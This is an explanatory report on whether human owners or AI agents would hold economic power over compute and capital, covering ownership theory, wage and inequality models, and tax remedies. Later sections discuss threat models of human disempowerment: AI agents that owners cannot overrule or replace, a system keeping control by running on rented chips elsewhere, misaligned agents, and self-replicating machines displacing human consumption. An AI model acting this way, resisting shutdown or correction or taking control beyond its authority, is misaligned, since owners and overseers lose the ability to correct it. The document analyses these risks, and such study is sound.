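# Who holds economic power when AI systems, rather than companies, direct compute and capital

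## What it means to own, control and direct compute

Economic power is the ability to decide what scarce resources are used for and who receives what they yield. In a market economy, people usually trace it through ownership. People own shares in companies, companies own land, machines and money, and the ultimate owners are presumed to be in charge. That account assumes that humans make the decisions along the way.

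AI agents cast doubt on the assumption that a company's owners control what it does. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines. Businesses are already experimenting with agents that pay invoices, rebalance investment portfolios and negotiate commercial terms with little human involvement, according to a legal commentary carried by Mondaq. If such systems come to decide how whole companies spend their money and run their machines, legal ownership could stay the same even though the owners no longer control those decisions. Who holds economic power would then depend partly on what counts as ownership and control, and partly on compute, which every AI system needs.

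### Compute and its owners in late 2026

Compute means the chips, power and data-centre capacity on which developers train and run AI systems. An AI agent might direct compute, but it also needs compute to direct anything. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing while stored on a disk. To produce a sentence or a payment instruction, chips have to load those numbers and calculate with them, and they have to do so again at every step an agent takes. A human manager locked out of her office can still telephone a lawyer, but an agent that loses its chips stops unless another copy is running elsewhere.

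The most detailed public estimates of who holds compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By this measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

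Those shares are almost a year old, and the owners have kept building. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, by the count of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and their guidance for the full year adds up to $720–740 billion. Most of that money goes to AI, though not all of it. The largest sites now draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centres in late November 2026, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the power that the computing hardware itself can draw. These were the five largest by that measure:

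| Data centre | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The figures are also estimates, based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

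OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, do not own the two sites in this table that are named after them. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from cloud providers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using about 1.58 million (plausible range 1.0 to 2.5 million), roughly a third of what Google owned. Google's other products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic, used the rest. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

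Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the word "owner" loosely, assigning chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria. Outside investors hold part of some clusters through joint ventures, and other clusters serve as collateral for loans.

### The parts of ownership

Ownership can come apart in this way because it is a bundle of rights, and an owner can hand them out separately. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré counted eleven elements of full ownership in an essay of 1961. For compute, four rights matter most:

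- deciding how the asset is used
- receiving the income from it
- excluding other people from it
- selling it

The example here is a data centre of 10,000 AI chips that belongs to a company with human shareholders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Meta's Los Lunas site at 53,100 Nvidia B300 chips, 118 megawatts and $4.5 billion. Assuming that Los Lunas holds no other chips, a 10,000-chip site at the same ratios would need about 22 megawatts and cost about $850 million. That is modest by current standards, as Colossus 2 has nearly sixty times the computing power.

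Suppose the company rents all 10,000 chips to an AI developer for three years. The company still owns the data centre, but during the lease the developer decides what the chips compute and can keep everyone else off them, including the company. The company collects the rent and can sell the site, though a buyer would have to honour the lease. If a bank lent money for the chips, it probably has a right to seize and sell them if the company stops repaying the loan.

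The distinction between legal title and de facto control applies to all four rights. Legal title is ownership that courts recognise and enforce. De facto control is the ability to decide how a resource is used, with or without legal title. An intruder who has changed every administrator password on a company's machines controls the chips, although the company still holds title to them. Normally the same party has both, because an owner who loses control can call on the courts and the police to restore it.

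### Residual control and the residual claim

The lease will leave some questions open, perhaps including whether the developer can run the chips so hot that they wear out early. The most influential economic theory of ownership starts from the need for someone to decide such questions. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes how he and Sanford Grossman asked in 1983 why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Their answer, published in 1986 and extended by Hart and John Moore in 1990, was that no contract covers everything. The theory defines owning an asset as holding the residual control right over it, which is the right to decide anything about the asset that no contract or law has already settled.

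Hart gives the example of a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and has a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be expensive for the plant. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, they could order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal and replace her if she refused.

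Hart acknowledges that the last step is the weak one. If the manager is indispensable, the plant gains little by buying the mine, since she can demand a huge salary increase for obeying. The owner's right to decide is only as strong as their ability to replace whoever carries out the decision. In a company run by an AI agent, the owners' control would depend largely on whether they could afford to switch to a different system or have people run the business again.

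The same theory can be used to ask who should hold residual control. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two branches. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, and puts in more when it expects a larger share of the proceeds. The basic result depends on two quantities. The first, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both branches together (λ = 1 means no gain). The second, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager could realise with her own branch and no headquarters.

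The parties divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the possible coalitions. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on who owns the branches is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, where α/2 reflects her ability to leave and take the branch with her. Headquarters' incentive is always at least as strong under central ownership as under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more when λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the worth of her effort by more than 60% to meet this condition.

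The result reverses when managers have local know-how that they cannot pass on. Branches then do better under local control, which is a formal version of Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this case for local control because it turns know-how into data that headquarters can copy and gives headquarters the capacity to process it. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, though they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation. In their model, headquarters uses AI as a tool, so their argument addresses which people will hold residual control but does not settle what happens when an AI agent also makes the decisions at headquarters.

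The residual claim on an asset is the right to whatever income is left after all other claims have been met. Suppose, for illustration, that shareholders put up $350 million of the data centre's cost and a bank lent the other $500 million. In a normal year, customers pay $300 million in rent. Power, staff and upkeep cost $50 million and loan payments take $100 million, which leaves $150 million for shareholders before tax. If rents fall by a third, to $200 million, the staff and the bank receive the same as before, but the shareholders' remainder falls by two-thirds, to $50 million. This exposure is the usual argument for giving shareholders the votes, since they gain or lose most from decisions that nobody has fixed in advance.

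Different parties can hold residual control and the residual claim. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital contracts, which often tie control to results. An investor may take control of the board if earnings drop below a set level, and the founder keeps or regains control as the company does better.

### Direction without ownership

An older account of the firm, Ronald Coase's "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), emphasizes direction. In a market, prices move resources from one use to another. Inside a firm, an employee changes tasks because a manager tells him to. Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. Somebody has to find out the prices, bargain, and write a contract for each exchange. *Software as a founder*, from the crypto-industry publisher Blockworks, quotes Coase's statement that a firm arises "when the direction of resources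 is dependent on an entrepreneur". Blockworks takes this to mean that an AI agent able to direct resources could form a company in Coase's sense, whatever its legal status.

That reading goes further than Coase did, but it brings out a difference between the two theories. As Hart notes, Coase stressed authority over people, while the property-rights theory stresses control over physical and other non-human assets. A highly automated data centre has mostly machinery to direct and few employees, so access to the machines matters more there than authority over staff.

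Shareholders in a large company rarely direct it themselves. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means documented this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance and found that shareholdings were often so scattered that no owner or group of owners could give orders. By their count, managers controlled 44% of these companies by number and 58% by wealth. Shareholders had a residual claim and a vote, but managers made the decisions and in practice had great influence over who sat on the board that supervised them.

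The companies that own most of the world's compute are a current example. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) relays a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, the five paid out 9.3% of their operating cash to shareholders, down from 27.4% a year earlier. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. American company law generally leaves such choices to the board. Shareholders who object can vote against the directors or sell, and some evidently did sell. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although slow growth in its search business also worried investors. Alphabet and Meta fit Berle and Means's description imperfectly,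 because their founders hold shares with extra votes, which give them control that ordinary shareholders lack.

An AI agent in charge of a company would take on a role that human managers have held for about a century. But a court can fine or imprison human managers, and a company can promise them shares.

### Legal personality and limited liability

Legal personality is the standing to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Human beings have it, and so do companies, which is why the company owns the data centre and its shareholders own only shares. Companies usually also have limited liability, which means their owners can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. If rents fell to $100 million, the example company would be $50 million short of its running costs and loan payments. The bank could seize the chips and the shareholders could lose their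 whole $350 million, but the bank could not pursue the shareholders for the rest of the loan unless they had guaranteed it.

No US federal statute, state law or commercial code provision recognises an AI system as an independent legal actor, according to the Mondaq commentary, so an AI agent can manage assets but cannot own them. The law attributes an agent's actions to a person or company, which may be its user, its developer or the operator of the platform it runs on. A contract an agent accepts may bind the company behind it even if no human approved the terms.

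The limits of this attribution are less clear. People tend to give agents broad goals, such as "maximize yield", and courts will eventually have to decide whether a strategy nobody foresaw was within the agent's authority. There are proposals for a different arrangement, including a June 2026 Delaware draft bill for an AI-managed legal entity.

### One data centre, four cases

An AI system can have four different relations to the same 10,000 chips. In the first two, the company from the example still owns the chips.

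| Case | Who decides its use | Who receives its income | Who can sell it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as tool | Human managers, under the board | The company, with the remainder due to shareholders | The company, through its board and, for a sale of the whole business, a shareholder vote | Managers and site staff |
| AI as manager | The AI agent, unless the board overrules it | The company, with the remainder due to shareholders | The company, through its board and, for a sale of the whole business, a shareholder vote | The board, through site staff; also the agent, if its access allows |
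| AI as legal owner | The AI system, by right | The AI system, after its creditors | The AI system | The AI system, by right; others lawfully only under a contract, a law or a court order |
| AI in control without title | The AI system, in fact | The company in law; in fact, whoever the AI system pays | The company in law, though a buyer might not obtain control | Anyone who can reach the power supply; also the AI system, through software |

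US law allows an AI system to be used as a tool, or to manage on behalf of a company that is legally responsible for its acts. An AI system cannot be a legal owner, because ownership requires legal personality. It could still come to control compute without legal title, regardless of the law.

AI agents may already have something like ownership on a small scale. Blockworks quotes Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain company EigenCloud, as saying that an agent owns something once it has an identity and the right credentials. His examples are all digital, such as a website, a payment authorisation or an app in an app store. In this report's terms, this is de facto control. A program that holds the only key to an asset can keep everyone else from moving it, but a court would still look for a person or a company behind the program. A data centre is much harder to control with a key alone,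 because it depends on a power supply, a building and people who replace broken parts.

An AI manager and an AI system that has control without legal title could look the same on an ordinary day. Both would assign jobs to the chips, set prices and pay the bills, and the shareholders might receive the same dividend. The difference would show when the board gave an order the system would not have chosen itself, such as dropping a profitable customer or selling half the chips. If the order takes effect, the board still has residual control in fact as well as in law.

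Switching off the data centre also stops the AI system that operates it if the system runs only on those 10,000 chips. If the system directs them from rented chips elsewhere, it keeps running and still has whatever accounts and passwords it holds.

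## The view that human owners keep economic power

One view is that human owners will keep economic power, whatever AI agents come to do for them. On this view an AI agent is capital, the economist's term for everything productive other than labour. A lorry has no claim to the money it earns for the haulage firm that owns it, and neither does an AI agent that runs a fleet of lorries. Its output belongs to whoever owns or rents the agent and its compute, so AI changes how much owners earn but not who the owners are.

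Current law supports this view, since an AI system cannot hold legal title. The view is also compatible with machines making most of the decisions. Shareholders have left such decisions to managers for about a century and still received the profits, so AI managers could in principle replace human ones without making shareholders poorer. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assume that humans will remain the owners in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay about inequality among people once machines can do all the work.

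### Wages and capital's share when AI replaces labour

Economists describe production with a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses one in which, at the limit, AI capital is a perfect substitute for labour. A simple version is:

Y = c × K^(1/3) × (H + A)^(2/3)

Here Y is output, H is the number of workers, and K is buildings, vehicles and other conventional capital. A is the stock of AI and robots, measured by how many workers it could replace, and c is a constant that sets the scale. Because the formula adds H and A, an employer can replace one worker with one unit of AI without losing any output.

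In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For a worker that is:

wage = (2/3) × c × (K / (H + A))^(1/3)

A unit of AI earns its owner the same amount as a worker's wage. More AI therefore lowers both the wage and the earnings per unit of AI, while more conventional capital raises both. Labour's share of income is total wages divided by total output, which equals (2/3) × H / (H + A), where H is the number of workers and A is the number of units of AI. This share depends only on the amount of AI per worker, not on conventional capital.

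A hypothetical economy has 100 people, all working, and 100 units of conventional capital, with c set at $90,000. AI that can do the work of 700 people arrives, and later the conventional capital grows eightfold. The example assumes that the 100 people own all the capital, old and new, in the same proportions as American households owned public shares in 2023. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% held 54% of those shares and the poorest half held 1%.

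| | Before AI | AI arrives | Conventional capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots (worker-equivalents) | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Conventional capital (units) | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Total output | $9 million | $36 million | $72 million |
| Wage | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Labour's share of income | 67% | 8% | 8% |
| Capital's share of income | 33% | 92% | 92% |
| Income of the richest person | $1.68 million | $17.85 million | $35.7 million |
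| Income of each of the poorest 50 | $60,600 | $36,600 | $73,200 |

The wage halves when AI arrives because 800 workers and machines now share the equipment that 100 workers used before. Once there is as much equipment per worker or machine as before, the wage recovers completely, but labour's share of income does not. By then the richest person earns 21 times as much as at the start and the poorest half earn about a fifth more, although nobody's percentage of the capital has changed. (These incomes are before the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which owners would have to pay.) With 9,900 units of AI, labour's share would fall below 1%, however high the wage.

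*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which lowers them, and the accumulation of capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which raises them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates this race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. When full automation took 20 years, wages grew slightly and then collapsed before it was complete, while the economy went on to grow by 18% a year. When full automation took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation was followed by slower progress on a long tail of tasks that machines could not yet do, and wages eventually recovered.

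*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar end point in a model where compute can perform all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to reproduce a worker's output, and labour's share of income converges to zero. If compute that does a bookkeeper's job rents for $10,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay a bookkeeper more unless customers care that a human does the books.

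Until AI can fully substitute for workers, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. The general formula replaces H + A with (H^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose AI starts out equal to the human workforce and grows sevenfold. Labour's share, initially 33%, rises to 58% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays at 33% if it is 1, falls to 18% if it is 2, and falls to 8% if substitution is perfect. Accumulation therefore helps workers more than owners when the elasticity is below 1, and owners more when it is above 1.

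### Trammell and Patel's forecast

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as every machine needed a worker, extra machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, and Piketty's argument would then hold.

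Their forecast assumes that machines can supply everything people want, or a close substitute for it, that capital is abundant, that governments do little to redistribute it, and that no great war or similar shock wipes out fortunes. Inequality would then start from today's distribution of wealth. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they put it at well over 0.9 for public shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital gained equally, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, which is above the highest national figure on record for income, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. They expect income to become even more unequal than that, because about half of what the poorer half of Americans own is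 housing, which gains little from automation.

From there the gap would keep widening as long as some people persistently saved more or earned higher returns than others. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot, and those companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today a founder with little money can build a company and become richer than people who inherited their wealth. In the essay's future, the entrepreneurs would be AI systems, which heirs could inherit as property. AI advisers would also make the investment decisions, so human talent would no longer change who is rich. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, saved the most and took the right amount of risk for long-run growth.

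This kind of ownership is very passive. Trammell and Patel sketch an economy in which the state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. People receive cash, vote and choose what to consume, but have no part in production decisions. Private owners who left everything to AI managers would be in much the same position, except that their incomes would differ enormously.

### Replies on returns and on the demand for human work

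The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that capital's rising share of income need not approach 100%. He thinks it would do so only if machines substituted perfectly for people, or if capital grew without bound and its income dwarfed wages. For capital to keep growing, the return on one more machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a machine that costs $100,000 would have to add at least $33,000 a year to output, however many such machines already existed.

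If the return ever dropped below that, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%. Rapid progress in AI helps machines replace workers, but it also makes last year's chips obsolete sooner.

The main disagreement is over how fast automated factories could reproduce themselves, which nobody has yet been able to measure, rather than over the depreciation figure. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips depreciate by 30% a year, but they expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than today's 5% or so. The dispute matters less for economic power than for growth theory. If people held capital in the same proportions as in the example above, a capital share of 80% would still give the richest 1% more than two-fifths of all income.

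Other critics doubt that people will want what machines make. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects creators to go on earning money from the communities that form around their work, though he concedes that this may be wishful thinking. Trammell worked out the best version of this objection himself in a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

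10 × (1 − e^(−M)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this model, machine-made goods can contribute ten times as much satisfaction as human services such as live music, but people value them less as they become plentiful, while human services stay scarce. With one unit of human services per person, labour receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. A mild preference for human services could therefore reverse the forecast.

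Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines will keep inventing new things for people to want. Coca-Cola could restrict the supply of its original drink as it liked, but the drink's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept introducing other drinks. People's time is also limited, and spending an evening at a concert means giving up more when the alternatives are better. Competition may also absorb any amount of machine output, as when two armies each need more of it than the other. These arguments rest on analogies and stylised models, and Trammell grants that sport and chess may remain exceptions. But even if labour's share stayed high, most of the money might go to a few star performers, with little benefit to the typical worker.

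Another reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to illustrate the principle for AI and human workers, but acknowledges that it does not guarantee human flourishing. The principle explains why humans might still have jobs, but it is much less informative about what those jobs would pay. As the example above shows, wages can recover and still make up a very small share of total income.

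### Concentration among the owners of compute

According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo concludes that most income will go to the owners of computing resources. The conclusion rests on estimates that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations per second, compared with roughly 10^18 for all human brains combined. On the view that owners keep economic power, the main danger is therefore that very few people will own the compute.

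Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a small number of boards and founders decide how it is used. The income goes to the shareholders, who are far more numerous but hold very unequal amounts. Dividing shares more equally would spread the income but might not weaken the boards, whereas breaking up the companies would reduce each board's power even if share ownership stayed just as unequal.

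Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power, and that it weakens people's incentive to invest in their own skills. According to one theory of democracy, industrial workers won the vote because they could organise and factory owners needed them. Trammell and Patel accept that people would lose this leverage under full automation, and that a robotic army could make revolts easier to suppress. They still think democracy could survive, because power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread. This is a weak argument, because an elite with better machines could also be better at preventing the damage.

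Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, disagrees about what makes inequality harmful. He would gladly live in a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and other people owned galaxies, provided he could enjoy it in peace. But he worries that wealth can buy political power, and he doubts that voters could make owners share anything once the electorate had neither economic nor military power.

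### Taxes, shares and public stakes

If the danger is that a few people will hold most economic power, the remedies are largely familiar. Trammell and Patel propose a global, highly progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They favour taxing inheritances because people usually care less about what they leave than about what they will spend, so the tax discourages saving less than other capital taxes would. Redistribution would also no longer weaken the incentive to work hard, because the economy would not depend on human effort.

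The practical obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move. Even if a data centre stays where it is, its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 5% a year, an investor who directs all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one. With returns of 100%, it takes no more than a year. A country that attracted enough capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then other countries could not use sanctions to force it to join a global tax. Land cannot move, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

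Albrecht argues that even a perfectly coordinated tax would hurt workers during the decades when labour still matters. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means investments must earn 10% before tax. People consume more and invest less until returns reach that level, and workers with fewer machines to use earn less. This argument treats all capital alike, but in the formula earlier in this section, conventional capital raises the wage and AI lowers it. A tax that discouraged only investment in AI would therefore raise wages but lower output. Once wages are a tiny part of income, Albrecht's objection matters much less, though the tax would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

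A consumption tax avoids much of the problem because it does not penalise saving. Tom Holden, in a reply that Mowshowitz relays, prefers one because he thinks unequal consumption matters and unequal wealth does not. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) finds that consumption taxes may serve as the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal sums, would be efficient in a simple capital-driven economy. But if large fortunes earn higher returns, ownership would still become completely concentrated, and a handful of people could control all the compute even if the tax paid for a generous income for everyone.

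Spreading ownership deals with control more directly. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small deposits in riskier, faster-growing companies and making it easier for such companies to sell shares to the public. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment at birth. Someone would have to stop the recipients from selling, and they raise the possibility of legally limiting how much of their capital people may spend.

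Governments could also hold stakes in compute for the public. In the last column of the table, a public fund with 20% of all capital would receive $13.2 million a year before depreciation, or $132,000 per person, more than twice the wage. A 20% tax on capital income would raise the same amount, but the fund would also have a shareholder's votes. Korinek and Lockwood assess sovereign wealth funds of this kind alongside windfall clauses and taxes on robots, compute and tokens (the units of text that language models process). A public fund would only partly solve the problem of concentration, because whoever controls the government would control the fund's votes.

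### The owners' power to replace the manager

Each of these remedies depends on an owner being able to get money or obedience from a company. Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel's forecast also depends on this assumption, without stating it. For the forecast to hold, humans must remain the main holders of capital, control their own decisions even though AI systems outmatch them, and live under institutions that keep respecting their property. He accepts that the conclusion about inequality follows if these conditions hold, but doubts they would.

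Most economic models treat AI as a tool, so they leave aside whether human owners keep economic power. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why treating AI as a tool may not work for agents. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an AI agent, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every event. Training fills the gaps in ways developers cannot fully predict or inspect. An agent may therefore pursue its goal very effectively while nobody is certain what the goal is.

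The view can still hold if owners leave decisions about compute to an AI agent and don't understand those decisions, as long as the agent carries out any order they give or they can replace it with one that will. In the example, the richest person's $35.6 million from capital is only an entry in company accounts until the companies pay it out. If the agents running the companies kept reinvesting the money and shareholders could neither overrule nor replace those agents, she would still have legal title and a residual claim, but she could not spend the income or decide what the machines did next.

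## The view that power passes to whatever directs the resources

Some AI researchers think human owners could end up with legal title to almost everything and little influence over what any of it does. On this view, economic power belongs to whatever directs compute and money, and legal title gives owners power only to the extent that they can change those decisions. In this argument, owners hand over decisions voluntarily, a few at a time, because each handover makes them money, so no AI system has to seize or steal anything.

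In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) does not expect that owning the capital of an automated economy will keep people in charge of it by default when AI-run businesses compete with one another. He considers it possible that people will stay in charge this way, and thinks this is perhaps close to the best outcome from a purely human perspective.

### How sensible delegation adds up

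*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, caused by many small advances in AI without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why the economy serves people at all. People partly steer it on purpose, by boycotting companies, going on strike and choosing products that fit their values. But it serves them mainly because it depends on their spending and labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because an employer needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to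 overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Competition would gradually remove the dependence on human approval. Suppose one haulage firm requires a manager to approve every route, price and supplier, while its rival lets an AI agent decide. If the agent decides at least as well and takes seconds rather than a day, the rival wins customers. The first firm can then copy its rival or shrink. Copying is the sensible choice for its owners whatever other firms do, even if they do not want a world run by AI agents.

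Several other pressures also lead firms to delegate to AI systems. A firm can copy a good AI agent for the cost of the compute, whereas a good human manager takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, and few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon. This makes delegation hard to undo. For example, a haulage firm that has trained no dispatchers for ten years cannot simply go back to using them.

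*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. This definition excludes dependence, temporary delegation and interruptions of control. People could still hold formal authority after that point, but it would have no effect. Those in charge might never notice a particular decision that took them past it.

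*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win business, but their work reflects different values from those their human members would have expressed alone, the economy begins to drift from those members' values even though humans still formally make every decision. For example, a purchasing manager who approves whatever her AI assistant recommends is still the decision-maker in the company's records.

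Consumers may also delegate their shopping to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that get people's preferences slightly wrong. These errors barely distort market prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of agents share a bias towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, and producers who respond to those prices will make the wrong things.

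Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme model, published by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in 2023, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than normal ones, and buyers cannot always tell the two apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers being unable to identify every mutant, so it supports inspecting AI systems at least as much as it supports pessimism.

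### Rich owners with little influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for people. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or become wealthier, through capital ownership or public payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Economic growth looks excellent, but almost all activity could eventually serve AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

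The absolute version needs a stronger assumption than the relative one. If people received all the profits of AI-run companies and could spend them freely, they could outbid anyone for land and food. They would run short of either only if AI systems had income of their own, if AI-run companies reinvested their profits instead of paying them out, or if most people owned too little capital to begin with.

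Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem from companies to the state. Governments today depend on their citizens for tax revenue, which gives citizens some leverage. Oil-rich "rentier states" rely much less on taxing their people and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits could also be less responsive to its citizens, who would depend on it for their incomes.

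They suggest other measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation. They expect measures that limit AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a restriction costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that restricts AI unilaterally may fall behind others.

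### Loyal agents and competitive pressure

The main objection is that AI agents may do what their owners want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once their labour has no economic value, and that power could then concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. But it sees little reason why the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursued goals their developers or users did not intend. A loyal agent would warn a chief executive that she was losing control and would hand it back when she asked.

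Defenders of the view reply that loyalty to a company is different from loyalty to the people in it. Suppose ten haulage firms have perfectly loyal agents, and all ten chief executives would prefer to keep humans in charge. Each agent truthfully reports that if its firm alone kept humans in charge, it would lose half its business. All ten executives delegate further, although they would all have preferred an agreement that none of them would. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another because this is faster, until they form a closed loop with no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

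This reply is strongest when there are many competitors. Even ten haulage firms would find it hard to reach and enforce an agreement, but two governments, or the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, have a better chance. So concentrated ownership of compute, which is the main danger on the view that owners keep power, would make it easier for at least some humans to stay in control. The objection does not show that everyone else would be protected, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* does not claim that it does.

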